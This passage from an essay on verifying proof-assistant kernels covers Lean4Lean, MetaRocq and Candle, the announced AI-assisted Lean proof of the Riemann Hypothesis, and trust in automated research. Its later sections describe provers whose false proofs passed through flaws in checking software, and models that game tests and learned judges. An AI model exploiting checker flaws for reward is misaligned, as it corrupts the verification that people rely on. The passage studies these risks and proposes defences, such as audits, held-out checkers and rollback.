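$$\text{infer}(E,\Gamma,e)=\alpha\;\Rightarrow\;\Gamma\vdash_E e:\alpha .$$

Here E is the environment of earlier declarations, Γ lists the types of the local variables, and the right-hand side means that the expression e has type α under the rules. A similar theorem holds for the equality test. If the test returns "equal", the two expressions are equal under the rules. The last step is to prove that each new declaration leaves the environment valid, so that the guarantee holds after any sequence of declarations.

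None of these theorems requires the kernel to accept every valid proof. No kernel for Lean can always give the right answer, because type checking in Lean's logic is undecidable.

The proof is much longer than these statements because real kernels take shortcuts. Lean4Lean has two versions of Lean's expressions. The program uses one, and Carneiro states the rules in the other, a minimal version with six forms. He has to prove that the program's operations on its own version match the rules for the minimal one. Many of the shortcuts also depend on general facts about the logic. An important one is unique typing, which means that any two types the rules give an expression are equal.

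Carneiro had proved unique typing on paper in earlier work on Lean's logic, but he found an error in the proof when he tried to formalise it. The proof sorted typing facts into numbered levels and needed the result of substituting a level-j expression into a level-i one to stay at level max(i, j), but the level can be as high as i + j. Carneiro therefore downgraded the theorem to a conjecture. He still had reasons to believe it, and his proof that Lean's logic is consistent can be done without it, but he needs some form of it to prove the checker correct. That an expert made this error is a good argument for machine-checked proofs.

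### How far the projects have got

Carneiro's later version of *Lean4Lean*, in the proceedings of the TYPES 2025 conference, reports correctness proofs for parts of the kernel, covering representative functions of the type checker. The work has uncovered one soundness bug, which developers have fixed. Some general facts about the logic are stated but not proved. Carneiro describes the missing theory of inductive types as a "known gap" and the largest remaining piece of theoretical work.

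This gap matters because the Collatz bug and August's clash of internal names both concerned nested inductive types, and attackers exploited the equality flaw through a recursion rule that the kernel had generated for an inductive type. A partial proof could also easily have missed the equality flaw. Every equality the kernel stored was correct, so a theorem that the equality test never equates different things would have been true of the flawed kernel. Only a theorem that covered the generated recursion rules could have ruled out the false proof.

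MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, has gone further for Rocq. In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, Sozeau, Forster and colleagues (2025) prove a type checker sound and complete for a large part of Rocq's logic. The checker leaves out the module system and some other features, and it takes the test for terminating recursion as given. They note that users had found about one critical bug in Coq a year on average. Stérin's AI search found seven in about 72 hours of compute, so the old rate partly reflected how hard people had looked. Rocq's users still run the OCaml kernel, and MetaRocq's theorems don't rule out flaws in that code.

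Candle (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022), a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, has the most complete guarantee. Its logic is simpler than Lean's, and HOL Light's original kernel has about 400 lines and ten basic rules. Candle's developers proved that every theorem the program exports is valid in higher-order logic, and their proof covers the machine code that the processor executes. They used CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has itself been proved correct. A mistake like Lean's reference-counting flaw, in the support code under the kernel, would have made the correctness theorem false, so the developers could not have proved it.

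| Project | Logic | What its developers have proved | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean4Lean | Lean's | Selected functions of the checker are correct | The theory of inductive types, Lean's compiler and runtime |
| MetaRocq | Most of Rocq's | The checker is sound and complete | Modules and some other features, the termination test, the OCaml kernel in daily use |
| Candle | HOL Light's | Everything the machine code exports is valid | The operating system and the hardware |

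### What a finished proof would still assume

Gödel's second theorem limits even a complete proof, but it applies to only one of these two claims about a kernel for a theory T:

1. Whatever the kernel accepts has a derivation in T.
2. The kernel never accepts a proof of `False`.

The first claim compares a program with a set of rules. T can often prove this claim, because it would be true even if the rules were inconsistent. If the kernel accepts every derivation, given enough time and memory, the second claim holds exactly when T is consistent, so a consistent T can't prove it.

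John Harrison, who created HOL Light, showed how close the system can get to proving its own consistency in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). He removed the axiom that an infinite set exists and used the full system to prove the weaker one consistent. He then added an axiom about very large sets and used that stronger system to prove the full one consistent. Each proof relied on a system stronger than the one it was about. MetaRocq has the same limit. Its developers assume rather than prove that computation in Rocq's logic always ends, because a proof would imply that the logic is consistent.

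Carneiro's earlier work proved Lean's logic consistent relative to standard set theory plus, for each whole number n, the assumption that n inaccessible cardinals exist. (These are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist.) Most set theorists regard that assumption as mild. The more practical worry is that the proof covers an older form of the logic. Carneiro explains that it no longer applies directly to Lean 4 because of nested inductive types and a new equality rule for structures, although later work covers some of the changes.

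This limit has little to do with the bugs of 2026, which were faults in programs rather than in the logic. A full proof of the first claim, extending down to machine code, would have ruled out every false proof that the kernel accepted.

However, a correctness proof relies on the formal rules being the intended ones, so the specification gap remains in the rules themselves. If the rules define valid recursion too loosely, a kernel can satisfy its correctness theorem and still accept a proof of a contradiction. Requiring a proof that the same rules are consistent would catch such an error, so both kinds of proof are needed.

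The formal model of the kernel must also match the program that runs. Lean4Lean's theorems are about functions written in Lean, but the computer runs the compiled version of those functions, which uses a runtime written in C++. Until August, the reference-counting flaw could in principle have corrupted the memory of a kernel with correct source code. Candle avoids this problem by including the compiler in the proof. It still assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes and that nothing else alters the program's memory. Running the same check on different machines helps catch random hardware faults, but not a design error that the machines share.

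Finally, somebody has to check the correctness proof. Lean4Lean's theorems are proved in Lean, and a Lean kernel with a soundness bug might accept a false theorem. This possibility is serious if an AI system writes much of the proof. Having several kernels helps, because the correctness proof is one fixed file that people can run through every available kernel and examine for as long as they like. Once they trust the proof, they can use the verified kernel to check millions of new files that nobody has examined.

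### The price of a small or frozen kernel

A small kernel is easier to verify, and freezing it spares developers from repairing its correctness proof after every release. Some ways of shrinking a kernel barely affect users. The Lean Language Reference describes a change that made the kernel reject an irregular kind of inductive declaration. The elaborator already rejected such declarations, so only people who sent declarations directly to the kernel could notice the change.

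Other reductions to the kernel would slow down checking. Without built-in arithmetic, a kernel that treats 1,000 as "the successor of the successor of …" needs about a million steps to multiply 1,000 by itself, while a call to GMP needs one. Libraries can define faster representations and prove them correct, but every calculation is still slower than with built-in arithmetic, and the proofs are longer.

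The kernel could also stop handling nested types, as in Lean 3. Participants in a July 2024 forum discussion with Arthur Adjedj considered going further and letting the elaborator also translate types that refer to one another. The difficulty is preserving the equations that such types satisfy automatically. If the translation lost some, users would have to prove facts that the kernel now confirms by calculation. Changing the rules of the logic to make them easier to verify would be even more disruptive. Carneiro writes that this would place a heavy burden on existing users, and he does not recommend it.

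A frozen kernel can still be sophisticated. *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle* (Abrahamsson and Myreen, 2023) adds a fast evaluator to Candle's kernel and extends the correctness proof to cover it, so the speed requires a larger proof rather than more code to take on trust. Extending such a proof takes experts a long time, and Lean's kernel changes often. For version 4.34.0 alone, The Lean Language Reference lists eight fixes and hardening changes to the kernel and the code it relies on. AI provers may make such proofs much less work to maintain, which would help the case for verification more than any improvement in the kernels themselves.

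Lean's users could also keep the fast kernel for daily work and use a frozen, verified one only for results that people intend to rely on. Even if the verified kernel were ten times slower than the official one, it would check all of Mathlib in under six hours of processor time. That is too slow for a training run but easily fast enough for those results. Candle shows that such a kernel is possible for a simpler logic, but for Lean, somebody first has to finish the theory of inductive types.

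## What this implies for trusting automated research

In 2026, AI companies began to announce mathematical results faster than mathematicians could read them, often with Lean files as the main evidence. The announcements don't always give the details a reader needs to judge how much to trust such a result.

### The October catalogue

OpenAI produced its October catalogue by giving about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Press reports counted 722 manuscripts in 372 families, but by 9 October the number in OpenAI's README was 719, according to Kang and Kim. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that some of the results without one could have problems. It also says that it departed from its fixed production procedure for two results, one of them the zero-free region of the zeta function.

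A manuscript without a Lean proof deserves at least as much caution as any other unrefereed paper. When there is a Lean proof, most of the remaining doubt is about whether the formal statement captures the intended problem, and OpenAI lists the review status of its formal proofs as unchecked. The large number of problems attempted adds to this doubt. Suppose 1% of the 4,000 problems had formal statements that were accidentally trivial, and the model proved all 40. Lean would accept those proofs, and they would make up 5.6% of 719 results.

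OpenAI's earlier releases came with more review per result. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that in May the company sent its solution of one Erdős problem to outside mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper. On 1 August it published ten results with Lean proofs and a file listing the twelve main theorems, with the location and axioms of each. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", which presumably means AI agents did the reviewing. Specialists can read twelve statements in full, but several hundred across many fields would need many volunteers.

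Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the October proof of that hypothesis, unlike other recent AI proofs. The proof is one of two results that OpenAI produced outside its usual procedure, yet it may now be among the best understood in the catalogue. A reader therefore has to look up the standing of each result separately.

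### A proof in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros govern how the prime numbers thin out.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he had a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

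A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), endorsed by the Lean FRO, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The communities based their argument on four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on 12 November for any claim that Lean has checked a proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

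Before trusting a machine-checked proof, a reader should find out who wrote the statement it proves, which axioms it uses, and which versions of which kernels accepted it. They should also find out whether anyone has stored the proof in a form that people can check again.

### Who wrote the statement

The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was in Mathlib before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. The statement is that any complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must return something for every input. Excluding 1 does not weaken the hypothesis. Lean reads the `1 / 2` in this statement as a real number because the real part of s is a real number,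 whereas it read the same characters as 0 in the benchmark problem about n/9.

The rest of the meaning is in the definition of the zeta function, which Mathlib calls `riemannZeta`. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a classical result involving the same family of functions. Proving known theorems is a good test of definitions, because a wrong definition would probably have hindered the proofs.

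Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote this statement, so the search could not have made it easier to prove. Volunteers put it in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. The exported file for this statement and four related ones has 51,692 declarations, compared with 1,468,418 for the whole proof, so someone who wants to know what the theorems mean can ignore more than 96% of the declarations.

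Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed that the Lean statement was the real problem. The joint statement contradicts this, since experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version. The newspaper's general point, that people outside the team should confirm that the formal statement matches the problem, is still sound, and other announcements have failed such a check. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean formalisation of an equivalence with the Riemann Hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, another forum user quoted a code comment describing its zeta function as a stub, or placeholder.

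OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is a harder case. De Moura told Superinteressante, for its article *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that members of the Lean community had rechecked the proof with checkers they built themselves, and that it passed. But checking the proof with more kernels cannot settle whether the theorem answers the original question, which the magazine says mathematicians still dispute.

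A theorem's name can also suggest a broader result than the theorem proves. One of Alpöge's other theorems is a version of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but Sutherland notes that it covers only Dirichlet L-functions, the zeta function's closest relatives. Number theorists also study much wider families of L-functions.

### Which axioms and which kernels

Sutherland's audit found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Alpöge's code uses Lean 4.33.1, which still has the string-slicing flaw that Trail of Bits used to produce a nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That exploit leaves an extra axiom in the list of axioms a theorem depends on, so the audit rules it out here.

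An extra axiom isn't always a sign of cheating. Rute could imagine an honest proof that assumes one important earlier result because it is too hard to formalise. But he thought that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Alpöge's proof uses a great deal of modern number theory without assuming any of it as an axiom.

The checking also used con-leche, a program Joachim Breitner had just written. The Lean and Mathlib communities say it comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. Lean therefore had a verified checker by November, even though Carneiro's correctness proof for lean4lean was incomplete. The table gives the results in Sutherland's log on the evening of 20 November.

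| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, Lean 4.33.1 | All 175,187 modules, one at a time | Accepted |
| Official kernel | The full exported proof | Still running |
| nanoda | The full exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | The full exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | All modules, one at a time | Accepted, five of them only with a higher step limit |
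| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | The full exported proof | Declined, because they don't support one of its data types |
| Comparator, Lean 4.36.0 | Statements, axioms and kernels | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running |

The entries for nanoda and the newest con-leche are the most valuable because both read the exported text. The module-by-module checks read Lean's compiled files, the format in which Hanson's malformed number got past SafeVerify in January. Nanoda and con-leche also have different weaknesses. Con-leche is a Lean program, so it relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, while nanoda is a Rust program that nobody has proved correct.

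The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel and con-ron among the checkers that accepted the exported proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, says that the official kernel's run in Sutherland's log was still unfinished on 22 November, though someone else may have completed a run earlier on another machine. The discrepancy affects how recent the verdicts are. Lean 4.33.1 contains the summer's repairs, but later releases changed the kernel further, so the verdict of a current official kernel was worth waiting for.

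Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs have unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right, though each program could have a different bug. However, according to his log, Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped both to find the proof and to check it. He did publish the logs, the files and their hashes (short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file), and dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

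### What the critics objected to

The checks that had finished by 22 November found no errors. The sharpest public criticism came from Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, who called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* In the same *Times* report, James Maynard of Oxford put the chance that the proof was correct at 98% or 99%, before the communities had published their verdict.

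The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, which a proof checker's kernel can't provide.

Lean can help people understand a proof like this as well as check it. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and isolates the hard part, an estimate that certain sums over the primes stay below $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ for every x between Y and $Y^{3/2}$, for arbitrarily large Y. Two kernels have separately checked a proof that the Riemann Hypothesis follows from an estimate of this kind. A reader can therefore study this second half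 of the argument without reading the first, and can see which half contains the new ideas.

### Checking again after a patch

Developers will probably find more bugs in Lean's kernels. When they do, anyone can run Alpöge's proof through the repaired versions. The exported proof is a 7.7-gigabyte download that unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda's run used about 37 hours of computing time spread over 80 threads, and con-leche's used about three and a half hours.

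Human refereeing has no procedure that somebody else can repeat to resolve remaining doubts about a proof. After Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka. Hales started a project in 2003 to have a computer check the proof and finished it in 2014.

A learned judge is quick to rerun, but the grounds for its scores are somewhere in its parameters, where nobody can inspect them. Suppose such a judge had given Alpöge's 250,000-page draft a 98% chance of being correct, and people later discovered that it scores long proofs too highly. They would have to discount the score without knowing by how much. A Lean proof is separate from the program that checked it, so the proof remains intact as evidence even if the program has a flaw.

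This advantage depends on what people keep. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that definitions and theorems written for one version of Lean could break in the next. The Riemann proof had a similar problem on the day Alpöge released it. The copy of lean4lean supplied with Lean 4.36.0 couldn't read the core library from version 4.33, so Sutherland had to build another. An archive should therefore hold the exported proof, the trusted statement, the hashes and a checker that still runs.

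According to Lean, Kim Morrison launched Palomar, a registry of Lean-verified mathematics, in August 2026. If a registry stores complete proof exports, its operators can recheck every entry after each patch and mark the ones that fail. They can't do that when part of a proof is missing. For example, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes paper, posted the same day as the Riemann proof, depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

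### A published theorem and a training reward

Alpöge's theorem is a single result that many people had reason to check. If a kernel flaw had produced it, somebody would eventually have found the flaw, Alpöge would have withdrawn the claim, and mathematicians would have lost some time. A developer who uses the same kernel to reward a model during training faces a different risk, because the reward changes the model before anyone has examined the proof.

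Last July, the report explaining the false Collatz disproof came out three days after the disproof was published. Suppose a training run rewards a million proofs a day, and one in a thousand exploits a kernel flaw like the one behind that disproof. In three days, the model would receive 3,000 rewards for false proofs. The kernel's developers can fix the flaw in an hour, but nobody can subtract those rewards from the model, because every later update built on their effects.

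The remedy is to return to a saved copy of the model from before the exploit appeared, as Meituan did with its prover. This is easy if the pass rate visibly surged, but if the exploit spread slowly, developers first have to work out when it began. If they stored every rewarded proof with its date, they can run the proofs through the patched kernel in date order until one fails.

Developers can also audit a sample of rewarded proofs with a second checker while training continues. If one rewarded proof in a thousand is false, a random sample of 3,000 contains at least one false proof 95% of the time. If one in a million is false, the same sample contains one only 0.3% of the time, so sampling will catch a common exploit but not a new one that is still rare. It also misses false proofs that exploit a flaw both checkers share.

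If training rewarded an exploit that the checker missed, the model may use it again in a proof written for publication, and the same checker will miss it again. A sensible precaution is to keep at least one good checker out of training and use it only on results that people intend to rely on. Con-leche served roughly this purpose in November, because it was so new that Claude is unlikely to have had much training against it.

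In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. He knows the field well, so this is good news for people who read published proofs, but it is less reassuring about training. DeepSeek's and Meituan's provers got false proofs accepted without being asked to, through flaws in the software around the kernel, and a model can repeat what earned a reward without planning to cheat.

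### Verified software

Companies now want to do for software what Lean has done for mathematics. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe how this works for cryptographic code. One tool translates the program from Rust into Lean, a library supplies a mathematical definition of what the program should compute, and AI provers prove that the translated program matches the definition. They write that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because the Lean kernel checks every proof.

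The proofs can be trusted if the kernel is sound, but the theorem is about the translated program. If the tool translated the Rust code incorrectly, or the library defined the wrong function, the program people run could be faulty even though the proof is valid.

The same questions therefore apply to software, along with whether the theorem matches the running program. The Ethereum Foundation gives an example in its guide to an announcement about SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces short proofs that a program ran correctly. The developers said they had verified its entire core against the official specification of RISC-V, a standard set of processor instructions. Like Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis, the specification is public, and the developers didn't write it to suit themselves. Their claim covers only the core, so readers still need to ask about everything else. The foundation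 notes that even a weaker theorem is useful, because it lets security reviewers concentrate on the parts that verification missed.

Cade Metz of *The New York Times* says that software is messier than mathematics, whose rules have been settled for centuries, and that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use a program. An attacker can look for whatever the specification left out.

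### Claims that depend on measurement

Most machine-learning research reports what happened in an experiment. Suppose that a paper claims a new training method cuts a model's error rate from 5.0% to 4.6%, and that each figure comes from a separate set of 10,000 test questions. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.046\times0.954}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.3\%.$$

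The improvement of 0.4 percentage points is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Lean could check this calculation and the statistical theorem behind it. But the theorem assumes that the questions are independent draws from the population of interest, and Lean can't check that. It also can't detect whether some of the questions were in the model's training data, or whether the researchers tried ten methods and reported the best.

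Kang and Kim argue that a program can settle whether a text is a proof because the answer follows from the axioms and definitions alone. A true error rate, however, is a fact about the world. A program can check that a conclusion follows from recorded data, but this doesn't establish that the data represent the world correctly. Kang and Kim also object to treating the independence of the data as an axiom, because the conclusion then depends on an assumption that nobody has established.

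Confidence in an AI system's mathematics therefore doesn't justify confidence in its other research. Alpöge's readers could accept 17 million lines from Claude because they didn't have to trust Claude. If the same model reports that a new training method makes AI systems safer, readers have to trust the experiment, and somebody may have to run it again. A second run takes about as long as the first, whereas con-leche checked the Riemann proof in three minutes.

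### How much research could become checkable

Others think this boundary can move a long way. The founders of &Truth, a start-up in Palo Alto, make the boldest version of this claim. One of them, Ilya Sergey, says the company's ambition is to "specify and prove all the world's software correct and secure". Another, Clark Barrett of Stanford, told Metz that the methods that settled famous conjectures can also verify software. Experts have needed years to verify software by hand, and AI systems might do it in hours or days.

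Another start-up, Axiom, begins with mathematics. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's AI agents have translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Researchers can now build formal proofs on material that Lean previously lacked. The company hopes that AI agents will rely on such verified foundations to write software and eventually to do science.

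thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a more worried argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and he counts the improvement of AI itself among those things. Understanding AI is less sure that success in mathematics will spread so far. Even if Yudkowsky is right, his argument is about what AI systems will be able to do, and a test is weaker than a proof. A model can pass a test of its error rate by exploiting the test, as models have done with learned judges.

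The optimists are right that a good deal of research has parts that a kernel could check. A paper on a new training method might include a theorem about how fast the method converges, a program that implements it and an experiment that measures the benefit. Suppose that these are sound with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 80%, that they are independent, and that the conclusion needs all of them. The conclusion is then safe with probability

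$$0.95\times0.90\times0.80\approx 68\%.$$

Perfect verification of the theorem and the program would raise this to 80%, which is a worthwhile gain. Reviewers would then know to spend their time on the experiment. Getting beyond 80% requires improving the measurement, for example by collecting new test questions after the model has finished training or by asking another laboratory to repeat the work.
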